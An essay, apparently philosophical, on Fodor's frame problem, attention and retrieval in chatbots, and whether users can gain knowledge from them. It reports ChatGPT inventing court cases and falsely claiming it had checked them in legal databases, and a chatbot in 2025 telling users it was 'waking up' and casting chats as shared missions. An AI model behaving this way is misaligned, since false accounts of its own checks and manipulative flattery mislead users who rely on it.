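Philosophers saw a broader problem behind it. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it must update its record of where the cup is, and of where the spoon is if there was one in the cup. It can ignore the date and the temperature. A robot with few beliefs could check them all, but one with as many beliefs as a person would have to check an enormous number every time it moved. Daniel Dennett illustrated the danger with a robot that is still working out the consequences of its actions when a bomb goes off.

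Which beliefs the robot should consider depends on its task. If it is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the surface under the cup is now exposed. A programmer could write rules for recognising each task, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that the robot would then need more rules to work out which features of the situation were relevant to recognising the task.

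### Fodor's argument

Fodor extended the problem from the effects of actions to beliefs in general. He thought that any of our beliefs might bear on any other. A detective might solve a murder by remembering something about tides, and a doctor might make a diagnosis because of a patient's hobby. Fodor also thought that the mind works by applying rules to sentence-like representations, and he doubted that such a process could find the relevant belief among all the others.

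Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, distinguish two arguments that people often confuse. One of them, the globality argument, is meant to show that computation can't determine what is relevant even in principle. The belief that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there. Yet the mental sentence has the same form in both cases, and on Fodor's theory a computation responds only to form, so a computation seemingly couldn't register the difference.

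Ludwig and Schneider reply with one of Fodor's own examples. The sentence "John loves Mary" adds three words to any text, but whether the new total is odd or even depends on how many words were already there. A belief about the wind could likewise make the same contribution to every plan and still complicate only some of them. This reply seems right, and it means a process made of local steps can be sensitive to context.

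The relevance problem is that a machine would take far too long to find what matters if it had to search nearly everything in its memory, whereas people often see what matters at once. Ludwig and Schneider call this an empirical puzzle, which further research might solve.

Fast search alone doesn't solve the problem of deciding what is relevant. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone has to think of searching for them together. Fodor also didn't think it was enough to point out that people use shortcuts and make mistakes. A shortcut limits what the machine considers, and he wanted to know how the machine could set that limit in the right place. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, admit that their theory of relevance doesn't solve the problem as Fodor defined it, but they think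 he framed it badly and that others take it too seriously.

### Schneider's reply

Schneider rejected Fodor's pessimism in her 2011 book *The Language of Thought*. Her main argument, which she also makes in her paper *The Central System as a Computational Engine*, is that chess programs have a relevance problem too. A program can't examine every possible continuation of a game, so it uses shortcuts to choose which ones to consider. Nobody doubts that a chess program computes, so having a relevance problem doesn't show that a system isn't computing.

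The argument refutes the claim that the problem alone proves the mind isn't a computer. But chess is an easy case in one respect, because its rules fix in advance everything that could affect which move is best, while almost anything might affect whether a picnic is a good idea.

For the harder case, Schneider presents an outline of a solution that draws on global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars developed and Murray Shanahan later applied to the frame problem. In this theory, many specialised processes in the brain search at the same time and compete for access to a shared workspace. The winning process's information then goes out to all the others, which use it to search again. This would explain how a brain could avoid checking its beliefs one by one. The theory explains less well why the relevant information should win, although it does say that reward signals help keep some contents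 active and replace others.

She also separates the engineering problem of building a machine that finds what is relevant from the problem of explaining how people find it. A machine that worked in a completely inhuman way would solve the engineering problem without showing how the mind works. Chatbots should therefore be judged first as attempts to solve the engineering problem.

### Attention

A chatbot selects information in two main ways. Attention selects from the text already in its context window, and a retrieval system chooses what to put there. In attention, the network computes a list of numbers for the current token, called a query, and another for each token it can look back at, called a key. It compares them as follows:

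score of token i = (query · key of token i) / √d

weight of token i = e^(score of token i) / (sum of e^score over all the tokens)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the model is continuing "Anna locked the report in the drawer. To get it back, she unlocked the", and consider only three of the earlier words. If "drawer" scores 3, "report" 1 and "Anna" 0, their weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The network then mixes information from the three positions in those proportions, so most of it comes from "drawer".

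Training adjusts the weights that produce the queries and keys until the network predicts text better, so nobody has to write a rule that "drawer" matters after "unlocked". A large model performs many of these query-key calculations in parallel in each layer, and some may track grammar while others track names or topics.

Standard attention compares each token with every token before it. This takes about half a million comparisons per calculation for a text of 1,000 tokens, and about 5 billion for a text of 100,000. This is close to the exhaustive search Fodor thought would take too long. It is possible because computer chips can make a huge number of comparisons at once and the context window is limited. Within the window, any token can affect how the model uses any later one, which is a limited version of the freedom Fodor saw in human thought.

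The formula also suggests why irrelevant text might get in the way. No weight is ever zero, so every token takes a share. If one useful token scores 3 and 10,000 useless ones score 0, the useful token gets only 0.2% of the weight. It would have to score about 9.2 to get half. Models therefore have to make sharper distinctions as the text gets longer. Training can push the scores that far apart, so this doesn't show that models must fail on long texts.

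### From a question to a passage

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems find text outside the context window and add it to the window. In a typical system, a program first splits the available documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. This step can lose information. If a bridge's name is in one passage and "It closed after an inspection" is in the next, the second passage no longer shows which bridge closed.

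A neural network then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents roughly what the passage is about. When a user asks a question, the network turns that into a vector too, and the program ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to the question, using the same formula that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to compare gradients. Two vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which have no simple meaning. The vectors in this invented example have only three, which stand for bridges, closures and damage.

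| Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question: Why is the Mill Lane bridge closed? | (1, 1, 0) | |
| The Mill Lane bridge is closed until further notice. | (1, 1, 0.2) | 0.99 |
| Inspectors found deep cracks in the piers at Mill Lane. | (0.6, 0.2, 1) | 0.48 |

The notice ranks first by a wide margin because it is about the same things as the question, even though it doesn't answer it. The inspectors' report contains the answer, but in words that the question doesn't use. Developers can reduce such mistakes by training the network on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that it learns to place passages about cracks near questions about closures.

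Many systems add a step called reranking, in which a slower model reads each of, say, the top 50 passages together with the question and scores it again. This model can detect that cracks would explain a closure, which the passage's vector couldn't reflect because the network computed it before anyone asked the question. But reranking can only help passages that made the shortlist, so if the inspectors' report came 51st, the reranker won't score it.

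Finally, the system puts the best few passages into the context window, and the chatbot writes its answer. Attention determines how much each part of those passages affects the words it produces. This stage can also favor close matches, since Wan and colleagues found that models were more likely to adopt the conclusion of a paragraph that closely matched the question.

### One criterion for millions of users

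Schneider asks what criterion of relevance a RAG system uses. It might be how often words occur together, how many earlier users clicked on a page, or how well a passage fits the context. In the system above, it is the closeness of two vectors, followed by a reranker's score. That doesn't explain much, because training produced both the vectors and the scores. Schneider's description of RAG as a symbolic search mechanism separate from the language model fits keyword search better than vector search, where the matching is done by another neural network that is just as hard to interpret.

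Schneider then asks what justifies the criterion a chatbot uses to select information. She is applying an old problem from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who asked what criterion we should use to decide whether something counts as knowledge. Whatever criterion we choose, we can ask what justifies it, and then what justifies that, without end.

She concedes that Chisholm's problem may seem too demanding, because it threatens all knowledge, not only what we get from chatbots. Her more specific worry is scale. People who look things up in their own ways make different mistakes, and one may find what another missed. If millions of people use the same chatbot and its retrieval system ranks the inspectors' report 51st, they all miss it. Most of them don't know that the system has a criterion.

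This worry is stronger for what a chatbot leaves out than for what it includes, because a user can open a cited page and judge its relevance but can't judge a page the chatbot never showed her. As Schneider notes, ordinary search engines also apply one company's ranking to everyone. But they list further results, while a chatbot usually reads a few pages and gives a single answer.

Developers can still test a criterion without first answering Chisholm's question. They can compare two retrieval systems by how often each finds passages that answer people's questions. This comparison requires a careful definition of what counts as answering a question.

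### Relevant but not enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that "relevant" can mean anything from being on the same topic as a question to containing the answer. It proposes a stricter test, under which a text is sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the text.

The statement "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because he might live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text also mentions that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Similarly, "Bob's mother was born in New York" isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born, although it mentions Bob, a birth and a place.

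The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. A page with the wrong birthplace would be sufficient, and the chatbot would still have to decide whether to trust it. The test therefore works when nobody knows the right answer yet, as happens whenever a real user asks a question.

To apply the definition to many cases, the researchers used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each text was sufficient. Its judgments matched people's on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Checking only whether the text contained the words of the correct answer matched people's judgments on 81%, so a text can often contain the right words without answering the question, or answer it in other words. This is a small-scale example of Chisholm's regress, because the researchers used the model to check the retrieval system and people to check the model, and those people relied on a definition that the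 researchers wrote.

Joren and colleagues then examined three standard sets of questions. In one, Musique, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient text, even though each had 20 passages chosen for it. Raising the limit on extract length from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly increased the share of questions with sufficient text, and raising it again to 10,000 made practically no difference.

Having documents also made the chatbots less willing to admit that they didn't know.

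| Model | Declined without documents | Declined with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this is an improvement, since a chatbot that has found the answer should not decline to give it. But when the text was insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined. The researchers suggest that having any text may make a model more confident. When the models failed with sufficient text, they also usually gave a wrong answer rather than declining, sometimes because they had not combined facts from different passages.

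The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text. In many cases they probably knew the answer from training, and in others they guessed between two options. Sometimes they combined the text with what they already knew. For the question of who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*, the model could read that this was a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but it had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. So a passage can be relevant without being sufficient, and a system that declined to answer whenever the text was insufficient would lose many correct answers.

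Joren and colleagues got better results by combining a judgment of whether the context was sufficient with the model's own confidence, and having the model decline to answer when the two together predicted an error. This raised the share of answers that were correct by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Training a model on examples of "I don't know" worked less well, because the trained model still gave wrong answers more often than it declined. All these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

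### Text that gets in the way

A model may have all the information it needs and still answer incorrectly because the prompt also contains irrelevant information. Joren and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Shi and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems. In a problem of this kind, Maria might pick 12 apples on Monday and 8 on Tuesday, including 5 green ones on Tuesday, and the model has to find how many she picked in total. The answer is 20, but a model that tries to use every number might subtract 5.

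The design is useful because the original problem contains all the necessary information, so a new mistake can't come from missing facts. It is also artificial, because school arithmetic problems seldom include a number that pupils don't need. A model that has learned to use every number will therefore usually be right to do so. A person reading quickly might make the same mistake for the same reason.

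Retrieved text can distract a model in subtler ways, because retrieval systems select passages that resemble the question. An article about another closed bridge, or about Mill Lane ten years ago, is more likely to mislead the model than a recipe is. Length also causes problems. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that models made less use of information in the middle of a long text than at either end, which they described as getting "lost in the middle". A larger context window therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use everything in it. Finding out how far current models have overcome these problems would take new tests, with irrelevant sentences, near-matches and answers placed at different points in a long text.

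### Searching again

Many chatbots now act as agents that search several times before they answer. After each search, the model reads the results and decides whether to search again and for what. In the bridge example, an agent might see that the notice gives no reason for the closure and search for "damage to the Mill Lane bridge". If the vector for this new query is (1, 0, 1), the similarity of the inspectors' report rises from 0.48 to 0.96 and that of the notice falls from 0.99 to 0.59.

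This improves on a single search because the model can use background information about the world to choose its next query. For example, it can search for damage, a common reason for closing a bridge, even though the user didn't mention it. The process is also a little like the global workspace that Schneider describes, in which each result goes back to the processes that search.

An agent also has to decide when to stop searching. Fodor described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and it has become a practical problem for agents because each search takes time and money. Joren and colleagues suggest that their test of sufficiency could help a system decide whether to retrieve more or to answer. That would work for the bridge, but it works less well when the first page gives an outdated answer that looks complete, because the text would pass the test and the agent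 would stop.

Deciding when to stop searching is hardest when the missing fact is one nobody thought to ask about. Suppose a user asks for a good spot for a riverside picnic on Saturday. The agent finds a meadow with parking and good reviews, which answers the question. But a power company has announced that it will release water from an upstream dam that afternoon. The announcement doesn't mention picnics or the meadow, so the agent will find it only if it checks what could make the river rise.

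### Does this answer Fodor?

Chatbots often find what is relevant across a huge range of subjects, far more than the chess programs in Schneider's argument could do. Since a chatbot runs on ordinary computers and every step is simple arithmetic, its success counts against the idea that no process made of local steps can respond to information scattered over many subjects.

Fodor could accept this and still defend his narrower claim. His claim was about systems that store beliefs as sentences and apply rules to them, and a neural network doesn't obviously work that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the frame problem gets much of its philosophical importance from the assumption that minds work this way. Some philosophers argue that the problem arises for neural networks too. By Schneider's distinction, a chatbot's success wouldn't show how people decide what is relevant.

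Chatbots seem to sidestep the problem of relevance through learning. Dreyfus worried that a machine would need rules for recognising the context, then more rules for applying those. A network doesn't need a rule to identify the context before it responds, because training has already shaped how it responds. Fodor asked how a machine sets the limits of its search. In a chatbot, those limits come from whatever reduced errors in training, which doesn't show that they are in the right place.

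According to Heemskerk and Piccinini's *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests that people use concepts partly to solve the frame problem and partly to get around it. One concept can narrow down what another brings to mind. "Green" suggests one range of shades in "green leaf" and another in "green sea", and we don't have to search through every shade to find the right ones. If Shea is right, machines are not alone in getting around the problem.

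Learned limits should work best for connections that appear often in the training text, such as the one between cracks and closed bridges, and worst for rare ones. There is evidence of this even when a model searches only its own memory, since GPT-4 often failed to name celebrities when given their parents' names. Fodor thought analogies were the purest case of his problem because they connect subjects that nobody had thought were related. Training is also least likely to have covered these connections.

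People miss such connections too. A beginner at chess often overlooks a threat even though all the information she needs is on the board, so it is fairer to compare chatbots with people than with a perfect reasoner. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) gives models the frame problem as a written prompt. Any test of this kind is limited because whoever writes the prompt has already selected a few facts from everything that could matter. A harder test would give people and chatbots the same large library, the same amount of time, and questions like the one about the picnic, where the deciding fact is in a document on another subject and nothing in the question suggests that it exists.

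## Can a person gain knowledge from a chatbot?

Even when a chatbot finds the right page and answers correctly, the reader knows that the answer is correct only if she has good grounds for believing it. What could count as good grounds depends partly on what kind of source a chatbot is. People can learn how deep a harbour is from the harbour master, a depth gauge or a carefully researched novel, and philosophers have compared chatbots to all three.

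### The harbour master, the gauge and the novel

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects the first two comparisons. Philosophers usually explain learning from an instrument by how the instrument works and how well people can read it. A fuel gauge, for example, is informative because the fuel level determines the needle's position, and drivers come to rely on it because it has been right before. Freiman objects that such accounts leave out the content of a chatbot's sentences and the many people whose data and software helped to produce them.

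Testimony fits a chatbot's sentences better, but most philosophers assume that only people can testify. A testifier must intend to tell someone something, be responsible for its truth, and be someone who can be trusted in the way people trust one another. On this view, a recorded train announcement is only fake testimony. Freiman also rejects the idea that a chatbot passes on the joint testimony of everyone who wrote its training text. He argues that those writers never intended to answer the user's question, and that crediting them would hide the responsibility of the company that built the system.

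Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs people get from a non-human source in ordinary language. The label is accurate, but Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that Freiman gives only a rough sketch and doesn't explain when such a belief would be justified. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* makes a similar complaint about new categories in general. It proposes treating a chatbot as if it were a human testifier, which lets philosophers reuse existing work, such as that on how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree.

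Freiman's objection to the instrument model also seems too strong. If a thermometer gave the temperature in a spoken sentence, we would judge it by its accuracy, as we do one with a needle. The more important difference is that a thermometer measures only temperature, while a chatbot answers millions of different questions, so one correct answer is little evidence that the next will be correct.

Iizuka instead bases the distinction on whether the user takes an output at face value. A user who does is treating the chatbot as a testifier, and one who corrects for its known tendencies is treating it as an instrument. For example, he sets a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late, and when it shows 1:55 he learns that it is 1:45. People can treat a human speaker as an instrument too. If a man sees every colour reversed and says the sky is yellow, a researcher who has studied him can learn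 from this that it is blue.

His example is translating philosophy into Japanese. ChatGPT often translated "defeat", a technical term in epistemology, with a word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. Someone who knew this could replace the word and still get a good translation. The chatbot's output doesn't have to be true to be useful in this way, as long as its errors are stable. Similarly, a clock that is always ten minutes fast is useful, but one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is not. A chatbot's errors are easier to learn than a person's, because users can question it repeatedly without being rude and share the patterns they find with millions of others.

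This better explains how an expert can learn from a flawed chatbot than how a beginner can. Iizuka could spot the mistranslation because he already knew the right term. The method also stops working when an update changes the chatbot's errors.

Mallory thinks that users play a game of make-believe with chatbots, and he compares chatbots to pocket calculators. A calculator doesn't understand numbers any more than a chatbot understands words, but we treat the marks on its screen as answers, and we can rely on them because they match the results of correct arithmetic. When someone reports that "Siri says the film is on at 8pm", the report is true only within the game, but it still carries information about the real film. People can also treat the words from a Ouija board as answers, but those words don't depend on the facts.

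Learning from a chatbot would then be a case of learning from fiction. A viewer of the film *Fargo* may correctly come to believe that Fargo is in North Dakota, but she may also believe the film's false claim that its story is true. Mallory says that internalists and externalists will disagree about whether her belief about the city's location is knowledge. He doesn't try to settle which chatbots deserve trust, because he thinks this depends on each system's design and data.

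Under all three comparisons, the user still has to find out whether the answers depend on the facts. A harbour master, however, may lose her job for giving the wrong depth, which is some reason to believe her even on a first meeting. A gauge, a novel or a chatbot provides no such reason, although the company behind it might.

### Five ways to check a stranger

*On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) lists five ways to decide whether to believe an online claim from an unfamiliar source, and argues that none works well for chatbots.

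One way to judge a claim is to rely on the source's reputation. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only how people talk, not what they talk about. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it couldn't access.

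A reader might also judge a chatbot's answer by its style. People who can write like physicists usually know some physics, because they tend to learn the language and the subject together. A language model can learn the language from text without learning as much of the subject, so its style is a much weaker sign of knowledge.

A reader can also check whether a claim is plausible, which still works for rejecting absurd answers. When Magnus asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention by that name, it once said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. But plausibility is a poor reason to accept an answer, because a chatbot can state a guess in the same tone as a fact.

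Magnus calls the fourth method calibration, which here means testing a source with questions whose answers the reader already knows. It works for people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. But ChatGPT could explain inductive risk well, a well-known topic closely related to the thesis, and then get the thesis wrong. Asking test questions first could even make its answers worse. When users asked about the thesis straight away, ChatGPT said it had no information, but when they had first discussed inductive risk, it wrote several paragraphs about the thesis, often terrible ones.

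The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. He also questions why a reader who is going to consult traditional sources anyway would consult the chatbot.

Magnus's examples come from a chatbot that answered from memory, and his argument about authority is weaker than it was. He discusses Othello-GPT, which tracked the state of a board game, and replies that its training text contained only games. But researchers have since read information about truth from the activations of general models too. His practical point doesn't depend on what a model represents internally. A user who wants to rely on a model's reputation needs to know its record on the subject, and users seldom know that record.

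Links to web pages make a bigger difference because they let users check what a chatbot says. If a chatbot today links to a court decision it cites, a lawyer can open the link and see whether the decision exists. She can then judge the court's website by its reputation and compare several sources in minutes. This also answers Magnus's last question, because a chatbot can be worth consulting to find pages, much as a librarian can help with a subject she doesn't know.

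But links help only users who open them. Someone who sees six references and reads none is judging by style again, since references help make writing look careful. Schneider adds that when she used GPT-4 in August 2024, it wrote its answers first and attached citations afterwards, so the citations often had little to do with the text. A system that retrieves pages before it answers does better, although its citations still may not show everything that influenced the answer.

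Magnus compares this with the worries people had about Wikipedia in 2006. Those worries faded partly because readers got used to Wikipedia and partly because it changed its policies to make false information harder to add. He can't see what the equivalent change would be for chatbots, or whether the companies would want to make it. Requiring a chatbot to show its sources is a partial equivalent, but users see only the result, whereas Wikipedia's editors argue in public about whether a source is good enough.

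### Reasons the user is aware of

Access internalists think that only reasons a person is aware of can justify her belief. Following a suggestion by Steven Gubka, Schneider says that someone who relies on a chatbot would need to be able to tell, or be confident that knowledgeable experts can tell,

1. how the system generated the output,
2. where its "reasons" for the output came from,
3. that nobody has tampered with it, and
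4. how to find out where something went wrong when an answer is incorrect.

Ordinary users can't do any of this themselves. Schneider thinks they can't leave it to experts either, the way patients do with doctors, because the experts aren't in a good enough position to do it. Even the engineers who built a model understand it only in outline. Outsiders can't examine closed models, and a company's own researchers may feel pressure not to publicise its defects.

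One objection is that human experts fail to meet the same conditions, yet patients surely learn things from their doctors. A doctor who recognises a rash can't explain how her brain did it. She may not remember which lecture or patient taught her, and her patients can't rule out that a drug company has influenced her. If she gets a diagnosis wrong, she may never find out why.

The objection shows that the conditions are too strict if they require an explanation of the inner process. It doesn't show that chatbots are as good as doctors, because patients have other reasons to believe a doctor. They know that she had to pass exams and could lose her licence, and that a second doctor could examine the same rash. Chatbot users could have similar reasons if independent testers published how often each system is right about skin conditions. An internalist could accept those results as grounds for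 belief without an explanation of the network.

A user can also satisfy an internalist more easily by asking for something she can check. Suppose a chatbot says that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Finding those factors by hand takes some effort, but anyone can multiply them and see that the answer is right. A user who does this knows the answer, even though she has no idea how the chatbot found it, because her belief now rests on her own multiplication rather than the chatbot's word. The same is true of someone who follows each step of a proof, or who reads the page a chatbot has found and understands why it supports the answer.

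In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2025) argues that people risk losing this kind of understanding. On his account, people have reflective knowledge if they understand the basis for a claim or, when they can't, consistently evaluate the reliability of their sources. They have a duty to do this in their own field. A pharmacist, for example, should understand why two drugs are dangerous together, while a customer may reasonably take the pharmacist's word for it. Language models can reliably pass on what people have already established, but they don't supply the understanding behind it. If professionals stop acquiring that understanding because the chatbot is usually right, fewer people will be able to tell when it is wrong.

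Hila argues from a theory of knowledge, not from measurements of what professionals do. Schneider's doubts about reliability should weaken as chatbots improve, but Hila's worry should grow, because people have less reason to work something out for themselves when the answer they are given is nearly always right.

### Reliable at what?

Schneider thinks chatbots fail the reliabilist's test too, and cites hallucination and the black box problem as major failures. Hallucination clearly counts against reliability, but the black box problem doesn't, at least not directly, because a process such as eyesight can be reliable even if the user doesn't understand it. Hila, by contrast, thinks language models come close to meeting the reliabilist's standard.

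Neither verdict means much until we know which questions it covers. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of common questions and 60% of obscure ones. If c is the share of common questions, its overall accuracy is

0.95 × c + 0.60 × (1 − c)

When people ask nine common questions for every obscure one, c is 0.9 and the chatbot is right 91.5% of the time. But its answer to an obscure question has only a 60% chance of being right. A user's own figure may also be lower than the published one, because people tend to ask about things they don't already know. If half of her questions are obscure, the same chatbot is right 77.5% of the time for her.

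Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any answer belongs to many classes, such as answers by this chatbot, answers about medicine, and answers about a rare side effect of one drug. Each class has its own success rate, and reliabilism alone doesn't determine which class matters. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't help, because it contains only the answer in question, so its success rate is either 0% or 100%. Magnus argues against quoting a single rate because accuracy can change with the topic, the wording of the prompt and the version of the system.

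A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest class of questions that the user can recognise before she knows the answer and that someone has tested properly. The class can't be too narrow, because a proper test needs many questions. If a chatbot gets 60 out of 100 obscure questions right, its true accuracy on such questions could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and with only ten questions the result would be nearly useless.

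By this standard, the belief about the obscure question is not justified if the user can tell that the question is obscure. She may be able to improve her position by asking the question again in several new conversations. Suppose the chatbot gives consistent answers to half of the obscure questions and is right on 85% of those, while it is right on only 35% of the rest. Its average accuracy on obscure questions is still 60%, but she now knows which half her question is in. Semantic entropy also relies on inconsistency as a warning sign. Magnus is therefore too pessimistic about asking one chatbot repeatedly, although he is right that agreement among its answers doesn't prove them correct.

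### When the model changes

Researchers may show that a chatbot is reliable on a certain kind of question. Schneider points out that the company may then update the model, perhaps without changing its name, and that the earlier result can't be extended to the new version without further study. She calls this the challenge of diachronic justification, "diachronic" meaning over time.

She worries that models will learn from web pages that other chatbots have filled with errors or that people have written to mislead models. She also saw a chatbot's behaviour change suddenly. For about a month in early 2025, ChatGPT apparently told some users that it was "waking up". Dozens of people sent her and other experts transcripts in which the chatbot had suggested contacting these experts to convince them that it was conscious. Such behaviour can result from an update, an attack or the way a long conversation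 develops, and outsiders without access to the model may be unable to tell which.

Taken strictly, the challenge would rule out too much, because people also change and we don't retest a doctor every morning. We assume that small changes usually have small effects, which is reasonable for doctors because we have long experience of how they change. For a chatbot, the assumption would need similar support, such as a series of updates that each barely changed its accuracy on medical questions.

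Schneider's wording allows for further study, so repeated testing is the natural answer. But the tests have to be detailed enough to detect a decline on one kind of question. In this invented example, an update makes the chatbot slightly better overall but much worse on obscure questions.

| Questions | Share of all questions | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 95% | 97% |
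| Obscure | 10% | 60% | 45% |
| All | 100% | 91.5% | 91.8% |

A company that tracked only the last row would report an improvement. Each test also needs new questions. Magnus observes that when a chatbot stops giving a ridiculed answer, it may have improved in general, or its developers may have fixed only that answer. He calls chatbots "moving targets" because developers can change them even between major updates, so a test result is useful only if users know which version was tested.

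Repeated testing can therefore answer the challenge for a stable version of a chatbot and a well-defined kind of question. It works less well for a chatbot that searches the web, because the pages it finds can change even when the model doesn't.

### How good is the user's filter?

A source doesn't have to be very reliable if people can tell which of its claims to believe. Iizuka shows this with a simple model. Let a be the probability that the chatbot's answer is true, and let b be the probability that the user judges it correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that an answer she accepts is true is

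ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

Suppose the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the user correctly judges whether an answer is true 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, she accepts 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so about 93% of the beliefs she forms are true.

This assumes that she is as good at spotting false answers as at recognising true ones. If she judges mainly by how well an answer reads, she might accept 90% of the true answers and 80% of the false ones. She would then believe 54 true answers and 32 false ones, so about 63% of her beliefs would be true, only three percentage points above the chatbot's own accuracy.

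Iizuka says that only experiments can show how good people's filters are. He suspects that people's filters for human speakers may not work on chatbots, because a chatbot's false answers may not come with the same warning signs. People also tend to treat a talking program like a person, which could lead them to apply the wrong filter without noticing.

Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators accepted well-written errors as credible, which supports this concern. The two lawyers also had a poor filter, despite their training and an obvious reason to be careful. One of them tried to check the fabricated cases by asking the chatbot that had produced them.

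The people best able to filter out a chatbot's mistakes are often those who least need its answers. Magnus cites the AI researchers Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who observe that these mistakes can be obvious to an expert but easy for anyone else to miss. A physicist can have a chatbot draft an explanation of her field and catch most of the errors, while a student reading the same draft may catch none.

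Personalised chatbots may weaken the filter further. In the transcripts that users sent to Schneider, the chatbot adapted its language to each person and presented the conversation as a shared mission. She thinks this makes users feel special, which encourages misplaced trust. The transcripts are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because they came from people who were worried or excited enough to write to her.

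### What could be done

The most ambitious of Schneider's six recommendations is to require outside safety boards that have access to widely used models and review them regularly. Such boards would give users the independent experts that her four conditions call for, and regular reviews would address the problem of changing versions. Her main argument for the proposal is that companies want to release models quickly and avoid embarrassment. She doesn't offer evidence that a board would make chatbots more reliable. To help someone with an obscure question, a board would have to publish error rates for different kinds of question, and it would still face the black box problem.

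She also wants companies to pass the problems users report on to their own safety experts and to the outside board. This would help with her fourth condition, tracing errors, because one user can rarely tell whether a wrong answer is an isolated mistake, but a board with thousands of reports could look for a pattern.

Her proposal for disclosure is mostly about privacy. She wants user agreements to explain what data a company collects and what goes into a user's profile, and companies to ask for specific consent before storing a profile. That could limit manipulation, but it wouldn't tell users how much to trust an answer. Companies could help more with that by announcing changes to a model and publishing its accuracy by subject. She also proposes international agreements, which would help individual users less directly, for instance by reducing the deliberate misinformation that models learn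 from.

Her last measure is public education. Hila similarly proposes guidelines for individual users, backed by institutional rules and, where necessary, by law. Institutions can require checks that individuals skip. A law firm could require someone to read every decision a chatbot cites before the firm submits it to a judge, which would have caught the invented cases in 2023. The case for teaching people to check depends on how much it improves their filters, and telling them to be careful may do little if they still judge by style.

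Specific habits are better supported than general caution. Asking a question again in a new conversation can expose a made-up answer. Opening a linked page shows whether it exists and supports the answer, though not whether the answer is right. Both checks take time, so it makes sense to save them for questions where a mistake would be serious. Someone who is only curious about the depth of a harbour can reasonably accept a chatbot's figure as probably right, but a captain bringing in a ship should check the official chart.
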